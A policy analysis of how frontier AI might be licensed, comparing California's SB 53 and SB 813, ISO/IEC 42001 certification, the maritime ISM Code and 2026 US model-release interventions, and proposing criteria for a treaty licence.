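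California's SB 53 covers frontier AI but names no standard. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer could probably comply by writing that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and found it unhelpful.

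SB 53 could still make the standard binding indirectly, because developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. If Northgate's framework promised to keep all its model training certified under ISO/IEC 42001, Northgate would probably break the law by letting the certificate lapse. It could remove that promise from the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

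SB 53 therefore treats international standards as a shared vocabulary and lets developers choose to bind themselves to them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this is too weak for a federal law and that agencies should be able to start formal standard setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that a state department must advise every year on whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider similar thresholds in international standards. ISO and IEC have not yet provided such thresholds, either in ISO/IEC 42001 or in ISO/IEC 23894.

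A newer Californian law, SB 813, deals with private organisations that assess AI. Legislators retreated from giving certificates legal force, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In an early version, a developer sued for injury or damage had a defence if an approved private body had certified the model. A later version replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the final text, which became law on 9 September 2026, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law does not require anyone to undergo an audit to develop AI.

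The definition of an audit also changed. An earlier draft described a check on whether a system met minimum safety or security requirements, while the final text describes a check on internal controls and processes. The two changes are consistent, whatever the reasons for them, because a court learns less about a model from an audit of the company's controls than from a test of the model. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the scheme voluntary and flexible. California has until January 2028 to set criteria for the auditors and must consider the work of international standards bodies, so ISO/IEC 42001 could still have a role.

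### Should certification be compulsory?

The case for compulsory certification is stronger for a licence to train a model than for a licence to release one, because before training starts there is no model to test. The authority can examine the plans, the security of the computers and the organisation that will do the work, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a ready-made way to examine the organisation. An applicant that cannot say who has the power to stop a training run is a bad candidate, whatever its plans are. Certification would also make later evidence more trustworthy, as quality assurance does in nuclear licensing. Starting would cost little, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft already have certified or audited systems, though they might have to widen what the certificates or audits cover.

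Cost is a weak objection to requiring certification. If certification cost a developer $1 million a year in fees and staff time, that would be 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer in California, and negligible for the largest companies.

Small companies might still object. Fortune (2025) quotes Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests in start-ups, who warned that SB 53 "risks squeezing out startups" and entrenching the biggest players. His warning was about a disclosure law, not ISO/IEC 42001. Audit fees are a weak objection to a frontier licence, because a company that can pay for frontier training can pay an auditor. Delay is a more serious problem. Auditors want to see a management system in operation, with an internal audit and a management review on file, and a new company has neither. It could wait many months for a certificate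 while its established competitors continued training.

The price of the standard is a problem mainly for outsiders, such as journalists and campaign groups, who would have to buy a copy to find out what a licence holder had promised. A developer applying for a licence can easily afford one. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar complaint from two non-profit organisations about four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. It held that the standards were part of EU law and that the public interest required free access to them. A treaty that made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory would invite the same challenge, at least in Europe.

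Industry's influence on the drafting is harder to deal with, because many of the experts who understand frontier models work for the companies that would need a licence. So far that influence has probably done little damage to ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard sets no limits that companies could weaken. If the standard became a condition for a licence, developers would have a new reason to keep it vague.

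These objections mostly concern making a private text compulsory, and have less force against requiring good management. A treaty could state the management duties in its own annex, which anyone could read and only the parties could change. It could then accept an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as presumptive evidence that a developer meets those duties, provided the certificate covered model training and unreleased models. A developer without a certificate could ask the authority to inspect it directly.

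### The ISM Code

Since 1998, a treaty has required shipping companies to hold management certificates. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, but the official inquiry also blamed the company. Captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers had dismissed the idea.

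Governments responded with a technical rule and a management rule. They amended the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) to require bridge indicators for such doors. Some years later they added a chapter that made the International Safety Management (ISM) Code compulsory, first for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers, and from 2002 for most other large cargo ships on international voyages.

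Much of the ISM Code resembles ISO/IEC 42001. It requires a shipping company to adopt a safety policy, assess risks to its ships, crews and the environment, define responsibilities, analyse accidents and audit itself. The company must also name a person ashore who monitors safety and has direct access to the highest level of management.

The state whose flag a ship flies audits the company and issues a Document of Compliance, which lasts up to five years with a yearly check. It then audits the ship to see whether the crew follows the company's system, and issues a separate Safety Management Certificate. Many states delegate both audits to classification societies, private bodies that inspect ships. Officials in a foreign port can detain a ship that lacks either document.

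Neither document is evidence that the ship is stable or has enough lifeboats. Other chapters of SOLAS cover stability and lifeboats, and ships need separate surveys and certificates for them. For example, however well the company is managed, a passenger ship's crew must be able to launch all the lifeboats and rafts needed to abandon ship within 30 minutes of the signal, once everyone has assembled.

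Several details of the shipping code would transfer well to AI. A shipping company cannot choose a narrow scope, because every ship that the code covers needs its own certificate. If each frontier model needed one too, Northgate could not have relied on a certificate from January for a model it trained in March. The code also lets a new company get an interim document for up to 12 months, and a new ship an interim certificate for up to six. A similar provision for AI would answer most of the complaint about delay.

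Governments also kept control of the code's text. They wrote it in the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency where states vote, and amendments bind ships only after going through the SOLAS treaty's procedure. The code mostly uses the word "should", as ISO/IEC 23894 does, but SOLAS makes its provisions mandatory. A treaty could also make ISO and IEC guidance mandatory, though any parts too vague to enforce would need rewriting.

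The ISM Code has a mixed record. An expert group that reported to the International Maritime Organization in 2005 found benefits in companies that took the code seriously, but lacked the data to prove that it had reduced accidents. In October 2015 the American cargo ship *El Faro*, whose certificates were valid, sailed into a hurricane and sank with all 33 people on board. American investigators listed the company's inadequate safety management system among the contributing causes. The ship had been allowed to sail under both the ISM Code and the technical rules, which still permitted old-fashioned open lifeboats because of the ship's age.

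Governments had regulated ships through technical rules for about 80 years, starting with the first version of SOLAS in 1914, before they added a management code. A frontier AI treaty that began with ISO/IEC 42001 would have a management code but no technical rules to accompany it.

### Licensing without published criteria

In 2026 the United States made decisions about individual models without publishing criteria. President Trump's June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models before release. Just Security pointed out that the order disclaims mandatory licensing and cites no statute that would allow it.

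On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the episode as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI added that this should not become the long-term default.

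*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal publication *Lawfare*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In early November, the administration was still refusing to release any.

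The criteria that officials applied are therefore mostly unknown. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the withdrawal of Fable to "security fears", and the GPT-5.6 decision depended on who would receive the model. No public account mentions a numerical threshold or an ISO/IEC standard. The unpublished framework might refer to one, but a certificate was evidently not enough to satisfy officials. Anthropic's three-year ISO/IEC 42001 certificate was very probably still valid when the company had to withdraw its models.

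American officials had the power to act quickly, which a licensing authority would also need, but developers could not know in advance what would satisfy those officials. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". Other governments could not copy the criteria or check that officials applied them evenly, which would make a treaty unworkable. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework evidently did not stop AISI from testing GPT-6.2 Astra before release, but a treaty would have to guarantee such access rather than leave it to an unpublished document.

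### INCITS 594202x, a standard for frontier AI

The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), an American standards developer accredited by ANSI, has begun work on a standard that might fill some of the gaps in ISO/IEC 42001. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced the project in June as INCITS 594202x, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. The project covers only the most advanced general-purpose systems and the whole process of managing their risks, such as advanced cyber and biological threats.

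ANSI invited industry, government, universities and civil society to take part. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is prominent in the project. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the standard in the announcement and was due to lead a public session on it in July with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. ANSI does not say whether the Forum proposed the project or will supply a draft.

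The Frontier Model Forum had already argued that general standards fit frontier models badly. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) says that testing under frontier frameworks differs significantly from testing of other AI, partly because developers first work out in much more detail how someone could use the model to cause harm. This difference is a good reason to write a separate standard, but it also means that the companies best placed to write it are the ones it would restrain. A treaty's parties should therefore be wary of adopting any thresholds it contains without examining them.

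ANSI gives no timetable, but the "202x" in the project's number looks like a placeholder for the year, which would put publication before 2030. The text may not contain requirements that an auditor could check, since the word "framework" in the title could mean that it will offer only guidance.

The announcement does not mention ISO or IEC either, but a national standard could become an international one fairly quickly. INCITS already organises American participation in the joint committee on AI, and ISO/IEC procedures allow a participating member to submit an existing national standard directly to the enquiry vote. The votes and publication would take about 24 weeks, plus time to deal with comments. The quarter rule would still apply, so a minority of countries could block the standard.

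### The criteria of a treaty licence

A workable licence would need at least the seven criteria in the table. SB 53 already requires developers to describe how they handle most of them, including how they protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Under a licence, an authority would also decide whether those measures are good enough.

| Criterion | What ISO/IEC 42001 or 23894 supplies | What is missing | Who could supply it |
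|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable management | Requirements for a policy, responsible managers, competent staff, internal audits and correction of failures | A fixed scope that includes training and unreleased models | The treaty's annex for the scope, accredited certifiers for the audits |
| Security | A general process for treating risks, which may include theft of the model | A set level of protection for the weights, and trial attacks to check it | National cybersecurity agencies |
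| Capability tests | A control on verification and validation, with tests that the developer chooses | The tasks, the effort, the number of runs and an independent tester | Government institutes such as AISI, with a reporting format from ISO/IEC or INCITS |
| Thresholds | A duty to set risk criteria, which the developer writes | The limits themselves | The parties, in an annex, with advice from the testing institutes |
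| Safeguards | A treatment plan and a list of controls with reasons for each | A minimum level of effectiveness, and outside attempts to defeat the safeguards | A technical body under the treaty for the minimum, independent red teams for the attempts |
| Incident reporting | Correction of failures inside the company, and optional controls on reporting outside it | A list of reportable events, deadlines and an authority to receive reports | National law, perhaps starting from the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice |
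| Power to halt | Abandoning the activity, as one option for the developer | A legal power to stop training or withdraw a model, grounds for using it and a right of appeal | National legislatures, under an obligation in the treaty |

Security probably has the most developed source of criteria outside the ISO/IEC standards. In 2024, researchers at the American institute RAND proposed five levels of protection for model weights, the highest designed to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The parties could choose a level for each capability threshold and ask their cybersecurity agencies to check that companies meet it. ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, would help with record-keeping, but as another management-system standard it lets the company choose its own level of protection.

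The power to halt is the only criterion that a standards body could not supply. A certifier can suspend Northgate's certificate, but only a state can make Northgate switch off a computer. The state needs a law that specifies the grounds for doing so, or it will end up improvising with export controls, as the United States did.

The criteria would also apply at different times. Suppose Northgate asks for permission to train its model. The authority accepts its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of accountable management, because the scope includes training, and a cybersecurity agency checks the data centre. The licence requires Northgate to let outside testers examine the model at fixed points during training. Halfway through, they find that the model can guide a novice in producing a dangerous virus, which is over the threshold in the treaty's annex. The authority halts training until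 Northgate improves its security. When Northgate later applies to release the model, its filter stops 60% of attempts at misuse. The annex requires 95%, so the authority refuses, although the certificate has remained valid throughout.
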